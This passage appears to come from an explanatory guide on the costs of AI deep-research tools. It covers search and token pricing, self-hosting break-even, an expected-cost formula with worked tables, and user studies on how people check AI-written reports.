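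Deep research costs more mainly because it does more work. Google estimates that a typical task for its standard agent involves about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens. Before any discount for repeated text, the same amount of work with gpt-6.1-sol would cost about $1.90, which is within Google's range of $1 to $3.

The length of the final answer is a poor guide to what a query costs. Puter's *Perplexity API Pricing* (2026) lists five charges for Sonar Deep Research, including one for reasoning and one for searches. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out an example in Perplexity's documentation in which a 498-token answer took 48 searches and 95,305 reasoning tokens.

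A self-hosted model is cheap per question only if people use it often. In Ai2's comparison of open research agents, API charges were at most about 25 cents a question, but an organisation with its own server pays for it even when it is idle. At an assumed $2 an hour, one processor left on all month costs about $1,460, or $14.60 per question at 100 questions a month and about 15 cents at 10,000. If the alternative is a deep research task at $2 per question, the processor breaks even at 730 questions a month, before search fees and staff time.

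### The expected cost of an answer

The price is often the smallest part of what an answer costs. The full expected cost is

*C* = *P* + *TV* + *EH*

where *P* is the price, *T* is the time spent checking, *V* is the value of an hour of that time, *E* is the chance that an error survives the checking, and *H* is the harm the error would do, in money.

Suppose someone whose time is worth $60 an hour can use either a quick search or a longer research run. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

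| | Quick search | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $0.35 | $2.00 |
| Checking time | 2 minutes ($2) | 10 minutes ($10) |
| Chance of an undetected error | 6% | 2% |
| Expected cost if an error would cost $50 | $5.35 | $13.00 |
| Expected cost if an error would cost $2,000 | $122.35 | $52.00 |

The quick search is better when little depends on the answer, and the longer run is better when a mistake would be expensive. They cost the same when the extra price and checking equal the harm avoided:

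*H* = ($12.00 − $2.35) / (0.06 − 0.02) ≈ $241

This leaves out waiting time because the user can usually do something else meanwhile. If the user sat idle for 20 minutes, the longer run would cost another $20 and the break-even point would rise to about $741.

The result depends heavily on the two error rates, which are hard to estimate. A trial would need about 190 questions per system to distinguish a 6% error rate from a 2% one with any confidence. If the longer run turned out to be no more accurate, the quick search would be cheaper no matter how much an error cost.

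A third choice is to run the quick search and spend the full ten minutes checking it. If that reduced the chance of an undetected error to 2%, the expected cost at the higher stakes would be $50.35, slightly less than for the longer run. This is most realistic for a single fact, where the user can open a second independent source, and least realistic for a list.

### When the report takes hours to check

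With an error costing $2,000, the longer run was the better choice because the user needed only ten minutes to check it. *DeepTRACE* found about 200 citations in a typical GPT-5 research report. If reaching the same 2% error rate means checking all of them at two minutes each, the checking costs $400. The longer run's expected cost then rises from $52 to $442, far above the quick search's $122.35, and it is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $10,000.

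Few readers need to check everything. A single claim is worth checking if

*qdH* > *tV*

where *q* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check catches the error, and *t* is the time the check takes. If 5% of claims are wrong, checks catch four errors in five, and each check costs $2 of someone's time, the threshold is $2 / (0.05 × 0.8), or $50. Claims that would do less harm than that aren't worth two minutes.

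For example, a report about a possible supplier might contain 200 claims. Five of them, about prices and safety certificates, might each cost $2,000 if wrong, while the others would each cost $5. Checking the five costs $10 and avoids an expected loss of $400, while checking the other 195 costs $390 and avoids an expected loss of $39.

The reader can get some idea of whether the rest of the report is sound by checking 20 randomly chosen citations, which takes about 40 minutes. If several don't support their claims, asking for a shorter report may be better than repairing this one.

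### How people read and check in practice

The formula assumes that people do the checking they plan to do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study of an interface that links claims in AI answers about research papers to evidence in those papers. The researchers guided participants to finish their tasks in about 20 minutes. More than half said lack of time kept them from using the evidence properly, and one reported relying more on the AI and checking less for that reason. The time pressure came from the study, and some participants treated the tasks as artificial. But many people also have deadlines at work, which may leave them too little time to open the links to the evidence.

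Polished reports may make this worse, since a reader under pressure could accept one because it looks thorough. FutureSearch (2025) described OpenAI's and Google's research reports as impressive at first sight but sometimes hard to parse. These observations don't measure how often readers accept a report for that reason.

Usage logs show how people read when no experimenter sets the task. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses logs from Asta, an AI research assistant for scientists. Asta's reports are divided into sections that users click to open. Users skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in 52.4% of reports. Many readers would therefore miss a warning that appears only in the introduction, so it is safer to ask for each caveat beside the claim it affects.

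Asta's users tolerated waiting if they expected a full report. Reports took about two minutes, and the share of users who left stayed near 11% for waits under five minutes. The paper-finding tool usually took less than 30 seconds, and waits of more than a minute raised departures by a tenth. Errors had a much larger effect than waiting. Only 10% of first-time users who ran into an error came back, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt succeeded. A confident wrong answer may not drive users away, because they may never learn it was wrong, so a tool's popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy.

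There are few good measurements of how much time these tools save or how many errors their users catch. An organisation can measure the time saved by recording how long the same task takes with and without the tool, including checking. To estimate the share of errors caught, it can put ten false statements into a report and give it to colleagues as part of a trial, with their usual deadline. If they find only four, *d* is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the harm at which a two-minute check becomes worthwhile doubles from $50 to $100.
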